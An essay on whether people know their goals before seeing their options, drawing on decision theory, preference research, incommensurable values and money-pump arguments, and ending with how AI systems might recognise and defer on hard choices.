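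The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong works on cases where the terms of a goal stop fitting the world. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes an AI system that learns from pictures of people, with "happy" written across those who are smiling and "sad" across the others. While the faces and words always match, it makes no difference which of them the system is rewarded for. Once it can change the words, they may no longer match the faces, and its old goal could refer to either. Armstrong wants such a system to notice this and produce several candidate meanings. Sometimes an old concept has one obvious successor. If the renter's employer let her work from home three days a week, her rate of 11 euros a minute would naturally become two-fifths of that, or 4.40, and she would then choose P from the original five flats. Other concepts have several successors,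 as when "temperature" came to mean both a physical quantity and how hot a person feels. Armstrong doesn't believe human values have a true essence that would always show which successor is right.

An AI system can make such problems worse by committing itself early. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers systems that commit to a strategy and later discover a consideration that would have changed the plan. This is more likely the earlier they commit, because they have had less time to think of what might matter.

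### Is an unknown value just another uncertainty?

One reply is that the renter already has a value for the duties but doesn't know it yet. She could then treat that value like any other unknown, such as whether her rent will go up, and use the standard methods of decision theory. She could assign probabilities to the possible values, take an average and use it to choose.

The standard methods, however, start from a list. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, explain that decision theory takes a person's options and objective as given. The person must also specify the possible states of the world beforehand, so the theory covers "known unknowns" but not "unknown unknowns". Dominitz and Manski warn that if she leaves out possible states, she may wrongly dismiss an option as dominated. Leaving out an attribute can have the same effect.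 L seemed to dominate R only because the renter had not listed freedom from duties.

She could add an entry for "anything else". Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, do this formally, using a choice between two drugs. Each drug may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has thought of, so there are nine possible states, and only four can be fully described. A person's choices can then reveal a "utility of the unknown", which is low if the thought of surprises frightens her and high if it excites her. Nobody can promise to deliver "the unknown consequence" if nothing unknown turns up, so the model allows a bet to deliver it only in states where someone has discovered it.

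Philosophers disagree about whether such an entry makes sense. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that anyone can grasp a category containing every possibility she hasn't thought of, though they accept a more modest entry for whatever she suspects she has missed. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-all categories and describes growing awareness as people becoming better able to make distinctions. But even if the renter can put a figure on surprises in general, that figure won't settle what she should do about L. Once she has read the lease, she knows what the surprise is and has to put a value on looking after this particular man.

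Treating that value as uncertain does help her decide whether to learn more before choosing. Suppose she thinks the duties are equally likely to be as bad for her as paying 0, 100 or 300 euros a month. The average is about 133, which is less than the 150 she would save, so if she had to decide at once she should take L, for an expected gain over R of about 17 euros a month. If she could first spend a few evenings with the landlord and find out which figure is correct, she would take L in the first two cases, gaining 150 or 50, and R in the third. Her expected gain would then be about 67. So if she can hold both flats, the evenings are worth about 50 euros a month to her, and she should visit him before signing.

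This assumes that the duties already have a definite value to her. She might settle on 300 after a bad night with the landlord and on zero after a pleasant afternoon, and regard neither answer as a mistake. If so, her probabilities describe which value she will come to adopt, not her evidence about a value she already has. She can still use them to decide whether to wait, but the average of 133 is not an estimate of what the duties are worth to her.

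## Do people know what they want before they see the options?

The renter's note left out looking after a landlord because she had never thought of it, but people also leave out things they know about and care about. In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) measured how often this happens. They asked MBA students to imagine choosing a business school again and list every objective that mattered to them. The students then ticked the relevant items on a master list of 28 possible objectives and marked the ones that matched something they had already listed.

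Two more studies followed the same plan. One repeated the exercise with executive students, and the other asked first-year students about the summer internships they were choosing at the time. These are the averages per person:

| Choice | People | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognized only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business school | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Business school (executives) | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
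| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The internship students had a week to think and a reminder halfway through, but they still missed about half of their objectives. People also missed objectives that were important to them. In the first study, 71% of the students had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. The executives ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had listed themselves, and 35% had missed the one they put first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed. They gave an objective the researchers had made up as a check only 2.9, so they weren't just rating everything highly.

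Bond and colleagues found a similar pattern at Seagate Software, where Keeney interviewed twelve executives about the company's aims. Together the executives named 39 objectives and later agreed that the combined list was what the company wanted, but the average executive had named only 14. Division of labour may explain some of the gap, since a head of sales has less reason to bring up product standards.

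The proportions depend on how finely the master list divides objectives. The internship list had separate entries for "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers", which a student might regard as one aim. But students could also match one of their own objectives to several entries, and Bond and colleagues thought they did so too generously. The studies also don't show that anyone chose badly as a result. If schools with a good reputation also tend to have helpful alumni, a student who forgets about alumni may still choose the same school.

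People can also think of more objectives without seeing the options. In a follow-up, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney gave some people the names of categories to think about. They warned others that important objectives were missing and challenged them to do better. Both groups listed more objectives, with no loss of quality.

### Stated criteria and later choices

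A person may list a criterion and then not choose by it. Eastwick and Finkel (2007) tested this with 163 Northwestern University students in *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited*. One to two weeks before a speed-dating event, the students rated how important it was that an ideal partner be physically attractive, have good earning prospects and be personable. Each then had 9 to 13 four-minute dates. After every date, they rated the other person on the same characteristics and reported how much desire and chemistry they felt. Later they said whether they wanted to meet that person again.

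For each student, Eastwick and Finkel calculated how strongly interest in a date rose with a trait such as the date's attractiveness. If students knew what they wanted, this link should have been stronger for those who had called the trait important. Using several measures of stated importance and interest, the researchers calculated 72 correlations between a trait's stated importance and the strength of the link. Two were significantly positive and one was significantly negative, about what chance alone would produce. The students' stated preferences were still quite stable. For example, their pre-event ratings of the importance of earning prospects correlated at 0.53 with their ratings a month later.

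The differences between men and women followed the same pattern. Men rated attractiveness as more important than women did, by about half a standard deviation, but it predicted romantic interest about as well for men (0.43) as for women (0.46). UT Austin's *Review of Research Calls Into Question Sex Differences in Face-to-Face Mate Preferences* (2013) describes a meta-analysis in which men gave more weight to looks than women did when judging the profiles of people they had never met, but the difference disappeared once people had met in person. Eastwick and Finkel suggest that people asked about their ideals report common theories about what ought to attract them, or that they can't predict in a calm moment what will excite them later.

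There are two reasons to be cautious about the speed-dating result, and the first is that the dates may have been too similar. In *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages of mate selection*, Li, Yong and colleagues arranged events at which each participant met two people with low status or attractiveness and two with a medium level. Stated preferences then did predict attraction. This makes sense if people use some of their criteria as requirements. The renter may sincerely refuse to commute for more than an hour, but her choice among the original five flats wouldn't show it, because all five are less than an hour away.

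The other reason is statistical. Attraction depends on many characteristics, so any one of them can explain only a little, and ten dates provide little data for estimating its effect. Zhao, Sidari and colleagues (2024), in *Speed-Dating and Simulation Data Explain the Discrepancy Between Stated and Revealed Mate Preferences*, used simulations to confirm that the link between stated and actual preferences for a single trait must therefore be weak. They also analysed speed dates between 1145 students in Queensland and found that stated and actual preferences matched for four of nine traits: kindness, intelligence, confidence and creativity. Across all nine traits the effect was tiny. When a student rated a trait's importance one standard deviation above average, the trait's effect on attraction was about 0.01 greater. These students stated their preferences after the dates, so the study provides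 little evidence about criteria set in advance.

### A larger test

A later, much larger study led by Eastwick was more favourable to stated criteria. *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching* (Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. Participants rated how desirable 35 characteristics were in an ideal partner, and rated their current partner on the same characteristics or, if single, the person they would most like to be with. Six further questions measured how strongly they felt about that person.

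Comparing the two sets of ratings directly would be misleading, because nearly everyone wants a loyal partner and people who are happy with their partners tend to call them loyal. The researchers therefore subtracted the average rating of each characteristic, which left only what was distinctive about each person's ideal and each partner. The better these matched, the more strongly participants felt about the partner, with a standardized effect of 0.19 (1 would mean a perfect correlation). When they also accounted for how well the partner matched the *average* person's ideal, the effect of the individual match fell to 0.11, while the effect of matching the average ideal was about three times as large, at 0.34.

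For single characteristics, the effects were smaller still. On average, a partner's level of a characteristic had an effect of 0.27 on a participant's feelings, which rose to only 0.31 among people whose stated ideal was one standard deviation above average. Eastwick and colleagues estimate that a study would need about 4500 people to detect a difference of this size reliably, which helps explain why earlier studies often found none. The difference was largest for being religious, which some people insist on and others would rather avoid.

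People were much better at saying which characteristics matter in general. If we rank all 35 by how desirable participants said they were, and again by how strongly they predicted participants' feelings, the two rankings correlate at about 0.85. Part of this agreement comes from characteristics that hardly anyone wants, such as "disorganized, careless". Loyalty was first among the stated ideals and second among the predictors. But being a good lover was twelfth among the ideals and first among the predictors, smelling good was fifteenth and fourth, and patience was tenth and eighteenth.

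Most of these participants already knew the person they were rating, so some may have adjusted their ideals to fit that person. Eastwick and colleagues therefore also surveyed Americans twice, about three and a half months apart. Of those who were single when they stated their ideals, 189 had a new partner by the second survey. For them the individual match had an effect of 0.24, the same as for people who had been with one partner throughout. Of all these results, this one is closest to the renter's situation, and it counts against the view that ideals stated beforehand are meaningless. However, some of the 189 may already have had their future partner in mind, and the effect was only 0.01 among the 687 people who were single both times and rated the person they most desired.

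We can't apply these figures directly to flats, which are easier to describe than partners and don't involve mutual attraction. But the distinction between general and individual wishes is useful for the friend who has to sign her lease. If she writes in her note that she wants a low rent and a short commute, she is probably right, but he would have guessed that anyway. He needs the note to learn how she differs from other renters, and the evidence on partners suggests that people's statements are least informative about such differences.

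### How the other options change a choice

The renter's formula assumed that her preference between two flats doesn't depend on which others are available. The best-known evidence against this is *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982). Suppose she is torn between flat Q, at 1000 euros with a 40-minute commute, and flat R, at 1100 euros with a 30-minute commute. Then she sees flat D, at 1150 euros with a 32-minute commute. R dominates D because it is cheaper and has a shorter commute, but Q doesn't, because its commute is longer than D's. She has no reason to take D, so it ought not to affect her choice between Q and R. Huber and colleagues found that adding an option like D made people more likely to choose the option that dominates it, in this case R.

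This is called the attraction effect. It violates regularity, the condition that adding an option to a list can't make people more likely to choose one that was already there. One explanation is that D gives people a reason to choose R, because R is clearly better than D. Another is that D widens the range of rents, so the 100-euro difference between Q and R seems less important.

Later attempts to produce the effect often failed. Sybil Yang and Michael Lynn reported in 2014 that they had obtained it reliably in only 11 of 91 attempts. In other experiments, the effect usually appeared when numbers described every attribute, as when a toaster oven scored 7.2 for durability and 5.5 for ease of cleaning. It usually disappeared when people tasted the drinks they were choosing between, or saw in a photograph how good a hotel room was. The original experimenters replied that nobody should expect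 the effect if people don't notice that one option dominates another, or if they already have firm views about the trade-off.

That reply limits the effect but also makes it more informative. A renter who has settled on 11 euros a minute prefers R to Q with or without D. A renter with no settled rate may be swayed by D, especially if she is choosing from a table of rents and commuting times and not from viewings. (An agent could exploit this by showing her D on purpose.)

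### Judging options singly and side by side

People may also value an option differently depending on whether they see anything to compare it with. The psychologist Christopher Hsee asked students in a 1996 experiment how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. Some saw only one of two dictionaries, and others saw both:

| Dictionary | Entries | Condition | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen with the other |
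|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | Like new | $24 | $19 |
| B | 20,000 | Torn cover, otherwise like new | $20 | $27 |

Students who saw only one of two music dictionaries offered more for A, which had 10,000 entries and an intact cover, than for B, which had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for B. Hsee argues that everyone knows a torn cover is a defect, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they can compare it with another.

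A related result has held up in replication. In another of Hsee's experiments, people judged a friend who gave them a 45-dollar scarf to be more generous than one who gave them a 55-dollar coat, as long as each person saw only one of the gifts. The scarf was expensive for a scarf, and the coat was cheap for a coat. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated 28 psychology experiments around the world, ran this one with more than 7000 people and found a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations, slightly larger than in the original.

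Someone who writes down goals before seeing any options has even less to compare than the students who saw one dictionary. If the renter doesn't know whether a heating demand of 150 kilowatt-hours per square metre is high, she probably won't mention heating, although it could cost her more than the rent differences she worries about. She will remember to rule out damp walls, because she doesn't need a comparison to know they are bad.

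The side-by-side judgement may still be wrong. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in 2004 that comparison can make people care about differences they will never notice afterwards. In one of their studies, people imagined having published a book of poems. Those who compared several sales figures expected to be clearly happier with 240 copies sold than with 80. Among people who considered only one figure, those given 80 expected to be about as happy as those given 240. If the renter sees two living rooms on the same afternoon, she may pay extra for three more square metres, then forget the difference within a month of living in one flat.

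### Are preferences constructed or discovered?

The classic evidence that people construct their preferences while choosing is a 1971 experiment by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which the economists David Grether and Charles Plott repeated in 1979. One bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and a 1 in 36 chance of losing $1. Another offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and a 25 in 36 chance of losing $1.50. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people chose the first bet but asked a higher price for selling the second. Grether and Plott had expected this reversal to disappear when people played for real money under tight controls, but it didn't. Psychologists and economists disagree about what such results mean.

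Slovic concluded that people have no fixed ranking of such bets. They look mainly at the chance of winning when they choose, but start from the amount they could win when they set a price. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson generalized this idea in their 1993 book *The Adaptive Decision Maker*. In their account, people have several methods of choosing, such as adding up advantages, eliminating options that fail a requirement, or going by the most important attribute. They use one they expect to give a good enough choice for the effort. A tired renter with thirty flats to consider might eliminate everything over 1100 euros, but with only three she might weigh rent against commute and take S. Her preference for S over R would depend partly on how many other flats there were. Cibulski and Bruckner add that people are especially likely to construct preferences when a decision is difficult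 or they have little experience of it.

Plott drew a different conclusion from the evidence. His discovered-preference hypothesis, published in 1996, holds that people do have stable preferences but need practice, feedback and real incentives to discover them. On this view, people's first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and inconsistent, which would explain the reversals, but their choices come to reflect what they want as they gain experience.

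The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson had produced some of the best-known evidence that context affects choices, but in 2008 he defended what he called inherent preferences. He argued that experimenters had concentrated on small shifts between similar options and neglected the larger question of why people like some things and not others. Someone may be disposed to like a product that doesn't exist yet, and the disposition will show only when the product appears. In one of his examples, a shopper can't tell from the label "medium" whether she will like a pillow, and the shop may well influence which one she buys, but she will know whether she likes it after using it for a few nights.

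Neither side claims that people can look inside themselves and report what they want. If Simonson is right, the renter may have a definite attitude to a 55-minute train journey and still write down the wrong limit. So evidence that people's advance statements predict their choices poorly doesn't show that their preferences are constructed.

An experimenter could test whether people discover their preferences or construct them by giving groups different starting figures and then the same experience. Suppose one group of renters hears that a shorter commute is worth 5 euros a minute, another hears 20, and all of them then live with long and short commutes for a year. If they are discovering preferences they already had, the starting figure should stop mattering, but individuals should still differ. If they are constructing their preferences, the group that heard 20 might still pay more at the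 end of the year. Convergence alone would not show discovery, because people might all be moving towards a figure they had picked up from one another.

The experiments closest to this design give mixed results. James Cox and Grether found in 1996 that the reversals between bets largely disappeared when people traded them in repeated auctions, as Plott would expect. But Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported in 2003 that bids in repeated auctions tended to move towards the last market price, even though other people's bids are no evidence of how much a bidder likes a gamble. This effect, which they called shaping, would make people more consistent without revealing any preference they had before.

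In a 2003 experiment, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec played people an unpleasant noise and asked whether they would listen to it again for a sum of money, which was higher for some people than for others. Those who had heard the higher sum then demanded more to listen to further noises, and the gap persisted as they gained experience. This looked like strong evidence that people construct their preferences as they make choices. But Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014 and found a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant.

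I don't think this evidence supports either view for all choices. Participants had never needed to put a price on the bets or the noises. A person can be quite sure that she dislikes a noise without having a definite price for putting up with it. This would explain why people are often consistent about whether they like something but inconsistent about how much of something else they would give up for it. A trade-off rate is a judgment about how much to give up, so the renter is more likely to have constructed her figure of 11 euros a minute than her wish for a short commute.

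### When stated goals predict well

Research on shoppers shows most clearly when advance statements are reliable. In 2007, Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta combined many studies to see when people's stated intentions to buy predict sales. Intentions predicted sales better for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for things people buy every week, and over short periods than over long ones. They also predicted better when people were asked about a specific brand or model rather than a whole category, and when they were asked about several products together.

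Several of these conditions involve familiarity. People who have owned a car know roughly what owning another will be like, and someone who names a particular model has probably looked at it already. The advantage of asking about several products together fits Hsee's results, since comparison helps people judge attributes that mean little on their own. An intention to buy a specific model is much closer to a choice than a general goal, so these findings probably overstate how well notes like the renter's predict choices.

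Her note is likely to be most reliable about things she has experienced. If she has paid 1000 euros a month for years, she knows what she would have to give up to pay 1200. Her limit of 45 minutes is closer to a guess if she has never made that kind of journey.

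## Can there be no fact about which option is better?

Experience makes people better judges of what they want, but it may not always give them a ranking. Imagine a woman who has worked for years as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. A law firm offers her 60,000 euros a year, and an orchestra offers her 45,000. She knows the hours, the colleagues and how each kind of work makes her feel, but she still doesn't think either career would be better for her. If she is right, she could not have settled the choice by writing a fuller note beforehand, because she had no ranking to write down.

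### The small-improvement argument

The obvious response is that the two careers are equally good and she can toss a coin. The philosopher Joseph Raz used this pair of careers in 1986 to argue that they need not be, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces similar arguments back to the 1950s. Suppose the firm raises its offer by 1000 euros. The argument then runs as follows:

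1. The law post at 60,000 euros is neither better nor worse for her than the orchestra post.
2. The law post at 61,000 is better than the law post at 60,000.
3. The law post at 61,000 is still not better than the orchestra post.
4. If the orchestra post and the law post at 60,000 were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By step 2, the law post at 61,000 would then be better than the orchestra post, which contradicts step 3. So they are not equally good.
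5. Neither post is better, and they are not equally good. They are incommensurable.

No value function can represent these judgements. The orchestra post would need the same number as the law post at 60,000 and the law post at 61,000, but those two need different numbers. The theorems about value functions are still true, but they don't apply to her because they assume that a person can compare any two options.

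Most of the dispute is about step 1, which requires that neither career is better, not just that she can't tell which one is.

### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

*Is incommensurability vagueness?* (Broome 1997) compares an adventurous career with a range of secure ones that differ only in income. We can vary the law post's salary in the same way. At 120,000 euros the law post would clearly be better for her, and at 25,000 the orchestra would. In between, say from 50,000 to 75,000, she can't rank them. She would like to add a rule to her goals, "take the law post if it pays more than x", but philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct x.

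On one view there is, perhaps 63,200 euros, and she doesn't know it. The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this explanation. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang describes a diner choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie purely by which tastes better to her at that moment. She has tried both, and neither tastes better. Whipped cream and cinnamon noticeably improve the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. The diner is the authority on how things taste to her, so she isn't missing any information.

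A defender of the ignorance view can reply that some comparisons are harder than others. If builders add a metre to a nearby tower, an onlooker can be certain that it is taller than before. But she may be unable to tell, before or after, whether it is taller than a distant hill, though there is a fact about that. The reply is weak for desserts, since it is hard to see what a hidden fact about present tastiness would be. It is stronger for careers, because careers last for decades and people often misjudge them. Chang's extrapolation from desserts to careers is the least secure step in her case against ignorance.

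Broome thinks "better" is vague, as "bald" is. There are many acceptable ways to make "a better career for her" precise. Some put x at 52,000 euros and others at 70,000, and nothing about her makes one of them correct. It is then neither true nor false that the law post at 60,000 is better, so step 1 of the argument isn't true.

His main argument for this view uses what he calls the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose a city is naming a suburb after the greater of two Australians, Exe and Wye, and it is false that Wye was greater than Exe but not false that Exe was greater than Wye. The judges can then name the suburb after Exe without hesitating.

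Suppose that at some salaries it is definitely false that either career is better. As the salary rises towards 75,000, we would expect a stretch where it is no longer false, but not yet true, that the law post is better, while it is still false that the orchestra is. But the principle implies that the law post is already better throughout that stretch, so the stretch cannot exist. The range where neither is better would then have to end at an exact salary, which is hard to believe when the comparison is so imprecise. This problem does not arise if the comparison is vague across the whole range.

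The principle has exceptions. The philosopher Luke Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries, but otherwise doesn't care about size. China is large, Ireland isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better for him than France, and it is not definitely false that France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. The same reasoning applied to France and China implies that France is definitely not large, which is a contradiction. In a chapter for *Value Incommensurability*, a 2022 collection edited by Andersson and Herlitz, Broome accepts the counterexample but calls it contrived, and still thinks the principle may hold in common cases. He also argues that vagueness explains why a raise from 55,000 to 70,000 brings the law post closer to being better, since the post is then better on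 more of the acceptable ways of making "better" precise. If instead both salaries are in a range where neither career is better, it is less clear what the raise has changed.

Chang offers a third explanation, that the careers are on a par. On her account, the difference in value between two options can have a size and a direction. Two identical servings of sorbet have no difference in value, so they are equally good. Sorbet is much better than a saucer of mud, so that difference is large and favours the sorbet. Sorbet also differs from apple pie, because a tart, cool pleasure is very unlike a warm, sweet one, but this difference favours neither. Options are on a par when they differ greatly in kind but are in the same neighbourhood of value overall.

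Chang argues that such options are comparable, using the question of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor, and we can imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. She argues that a small improvement of a single kind can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Critics answer that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand is still a heap when only one grain is left.

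She objects to the vagueness view. If there were merely no settled answer about which option is better, she argues, drawing a line anywhere would be a perfectly good way to decide. But choosing a career by tossing a coin seems irrational to her. Her objection is persuasive for careers, but less so for small choices such as where to spend a weekend.

The three views have different consequences for goals fixed in advance. If the woman just doesn't know which career is better, her values already settle the choice, and she should look for more information or ask someone who knows her well. If "better" is vague, she can write any x between 50,000 and 75,000 into her note without contradicting anything she wanted before, but she will be making her goal more precise, not reporting the one she had. If the careers are on a par, an exact x misdescribes her values, although she may adopt one as a decision.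 All three views agree about salaries of 25,000 and 120,000, so her goals can still settle choices between options that are far enough apart.

### A sequence of trades that loses money

The economist Amartya Sen distinguishes choosing an option that is at least as good as every other from choosing one that no other option beats. The second standard is weaker, and if the woman only has to meet that one, she may take either post. Critics say that this freedom can cost her money. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) explains the general form of their argument, in which someone who breaks an alleged rule of rationality ends up paying for what she could have kept for free, though she knew in advance which offers were coming.

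Suppose the woman starts with the law post at 61,000 euros.

| Trade | She gives up | She gets | Why she may accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law post at 61,000 | Orchestra post | Neither is better |
| 2 | Orchestra post | Law post at 60,000 | Neither is better |
| 3 | Law post at 60,000 and a fee of 500 euros | Law post at 61,000 | The raise is worth more than the fee |

She is back where she started, minus 500 euros. Ten rounds would cost her 5000.

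This argument is weaker than the corresponding one against circular preferences. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade, whereas the woman wants to make only trade 3 and is merely permitted to make trades 1 and 2. The argument therefore shows only that she might lose money.

The standard reply is that she can protect herself by following a rule against accepting any option worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has given up the law post at 61,000, the rule forbids her to take the one at 60,000, and the sequence stops at trade 2. She doesn't have to rank law against music to follow it. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay from a debate about how advanced AI systems will behave, stresses that money-pump arguments need substantive assumptions. It disputes the assumption that what is rational now depends only on what can still happen, not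 on which options the person has passed up.

A woman who follows the rule still has an incomplete ranking, even though she now always keeps the orchestra post when someone offers her the law post at 60,000. She keeps it only because of her history. If those two posts had been her first offers, she could have taken either. An observer who knew her goals but not her past choices could not predict what she would do.

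The three diagnoses also disagree about whether she has made a mistake. On the ignorance view, trade 1 or trade 2 must be a mistake. If the law post at 61,000 is better than the orchestra post, trade 1 is a loss. If it isn't, the orchestra post is better than the law post at 60,000, so trade 2 is a loss. The same reasoning holds for every precise meaning of "better", so she has also made a mistake on the vagueness view, though there may be no fact about which trade it was. The two trades can both be faultless, taken one at a time, only if the options are on a par.

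People choosing between real careers have further protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hardly anyone who kept switching between two careers would succeed in either. A person may also come to value her career more after choosing it.

### Working out what the goal means

Aristotle wrote that people deliberate about what contributes to their ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor, for instance, doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. Aurel Kolnai disagreed in "Deliberation Is of Ends" (1962), arguing that people often have to weigh one end against another. In the 1970s David Wiggins proposed a more generous reading of Aristotle, in which "what contributes to" an end includes whatever would count as achieving it. Someone who wants a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday usually needs to work out which of the things she could realistically have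 would count as one, rather than how to get it.

Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of practical reasoning in the 1990s. Specifying an end means adding details, such as how, when and for whom, so that whatever satisfies the detailed version also satisfies the original. People can judge a specification by how well it fits with their other ends.

Suppose the woman's goals included "financial security". After some thought, she takes this to mean never again having to borrow from her parents. The orchestra's salary is enough for that, so security no longer counts against music. She might instead have taken it to mean owning a house in the city, which only the law post would pay for. Both are reasonable interpretations of her original goal, which ruled out some others but didn't settle which of these two to adopt.

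A sceptic will say that she only discovered what she wanted all along. That is surely true in many cases, since people overlook about half of their own objectives when they list them. If it is true here, deciding that security meant owning a house would have been a mistake, and something in her earlier life should show it, such as her shame whenever she asked her parents for money. But she might have been able to live by either meaning without ever feeling that she had misread herself. The sceptic can still insist that she had a hidden preference for one of them, but if the only evidence for that preference is her decision, it doesn't explain the decision.

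Chang goes further and holds that people can create reasons by committing themselves. When the reasons they already have leave two options on a par, they can put their will behind some feature of one of them. If the woman commits herself to music, she gains a reason to refuse the firm's next offer. In his 2022 chapter, Broome replies that the woman still has to weigh the values she has created against her other values, and may again face incommensurable options.

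### When seeing the option is not enough

The woman had experience of both careers, but often one of the options is a life that the person has never lived. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), L. A. Paul argued that some experiences, such as becoming a parent, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and may also change what they care about. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, explains that each effect causes a different problem. Someone without children can't know what being a parent will be worth to her. And if she now loves parties but would come to prefer evenings at home, standard decision theory doesn't determine how to weigh her present preferences against her future ones.

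The renter could find out how burdensome the landlord would be by spending a few evenings with him. Nobody can try out parenthood this way, and minding a friend's baby is a poor substitute. So showing a person her options before asking for her goals wouldn't be enough.

She can still ask parents or read studies of how satisfied they are. Paul objects that she would then be choosing by other people's values. Villiger extends the objection to AI systems that predict a person's preferences from her messages and photographs. Such a system may detect that she watches a lot of baby videos, but it can infer how she would value parenthood only by generalizing from other people. This seems a better reason for caution than for ignoring the prediction. People rely on other patients' experiences when they consider an unfamiliar treatment, and predictions from a system that had proved accurate for people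 very like her would be worth having. But even if she knew exactly how she would change, she would still have to decide whether to choose by her current values or by those she would acquire.

Paul suggests that people can choose according to whether they want to discover what the new life is like. A person can have that goal in advance, but it is different from the goal of living the life that is best for her.

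### Can an AI system recognize a hard choice?

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) argues that parity limits what people can delegate to machines. Developers train a machine-learning system with an objective function, which gives each result a single number. One number can only be higher than, lower than or equal to another. Goodman concludes that if two definitions of fairness are on a par, people have to commit to one before a system can apply it. Chang proposed in a 2024 essay that a machine stop at hard choices and wait for a human to decide.

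Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, complains that neither of them makes clear which AI systems they mean or what goes wrong if a system can't recognize hard choices. Wang's own argument concerns agents that pursue several objectives by optimization. Some add the objectives up with fixed weights, which always produces a winner or a tie. Others find the Pareto-optimal options, but this doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Preventing a genocide doesn't dominate having a piece of cake, since only one of the two options includes cake, yet nobody finds the choice hard. Two options that a person considers exactly equally good can both be Pareto-optimal as well. Wang calls this inability to recognize incommensurable options the *identification problem*, and derives three difficulties for aligning AI with human values:

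- *Blockage.* Experts might agree with certainty that no exact weighting of efficiency against fairness is correct. A system that needs exact weights can't represent what they agree on.
- *Untrustworthiness.* A student of Jean-Paul Sartre's had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who needed him. People would distrust someone who found that choice easy, and may distrust a machine for the same reason.
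- *Unreliability.* A traveller who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by deliberating. A system that learns from her choice can't tell which.

Offering a small discount on Barcelona partly solves the unreliability problem. If the traveller regarded the cities as equally good, the discount should make her switch from Lisbon, so if she doesn't switch, she didn't regard them as equal. But she might stay with Lisbon because she prefers it or because she is unsure which city is better, so the test can't establish that the cities are incommensurable.

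Wang also proposes a way to recognize hard choices. The system would hold several sets of weights, each a permissible way to trade off the objectives, and treat one option as better only if it comes out ahead on all of them. Suppose the renter regards both 9 and 13 euros a minute as reasonable rates. At 9, flat Q (1000 euros, 40 minutes) beats flat R (1100 euros, 30 minutes) by the equivalent of 10 euros. At 13, R beats Q by 30. The system would flag this choice as hard. If R's rent fell by 5 euros, Q would still win at 9 and R at 13, so the choice would remain hard, as the small-improvement argument requires. If it fell by 20, R would win at both rates.

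This proposal shows that the identification problem affects agents with a single set of weights and agents that stop at the Pareto-optimal options, but not every system that calculates with numbers. Robust ordinal regression, which keeps every value function that fits a person's answers, already makes this kind of comparison. Some designs for AI systems that defer to people rely on incomplete preferences. So the argument about optimization doesn't support Wang's claim that all current AI agents have the problem. Many agents are built on language models, and Wang concedes that the argument may not apply to them directly. Wang replies that they only play the part of a decision-maker and that no study has shown that they can recognize incommensurable options, but a lack of studies is not evidence that they can't.

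However, a system with several sets of weights can't tell from the calculation alone why the sets disagree. The rates 9 and 13 might both be permissible, or the renter might have one true rate that the system hasn't learned yet. The comparison is the same in both cases, but in the second the system should ask her more questions, while in the first she may have no answer to give. Broome's worry about exact boundaries also applies, because with these two rates the choice stops being hard when R's rent falls below exactly 1090 euros.

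Even a system that recognized hard choices would face what Wang calls the *resolution problem*. An agent that resolves a hard choice, rather than picking at random, has to come to prefer one option by deliberating, which may mean revising its own objectives. Existing systems that adjust their objectives do so within frameworks that people designed. Wang doubts that giving them more freedom would be wise, since they might revise their objectives in ways nobody wants. A system also can't always stop to ask a human, for instance in a moving car.

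Delegating the choice adds a further difficulty. If the renter's friend resolved the choice between Q and R by changing his own priorities, he would have a preference, but the renter still wouldn't. He could tell her that her note allows either flat and ask which she wants to commit to. If he couldn't reach her, he would have to pick one and should tell her afterwards that he had picked it.

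## How does interactive decision making by trade-offs work?

If a friend finds that the renter's note allows both Q and R, he or she can call the renter and ask which she wants. Interactive methods turn such conversations into a procedure. The person states provisional goals, sees which options they lead to, and revises the goals, repeating this until she is ready to choose.

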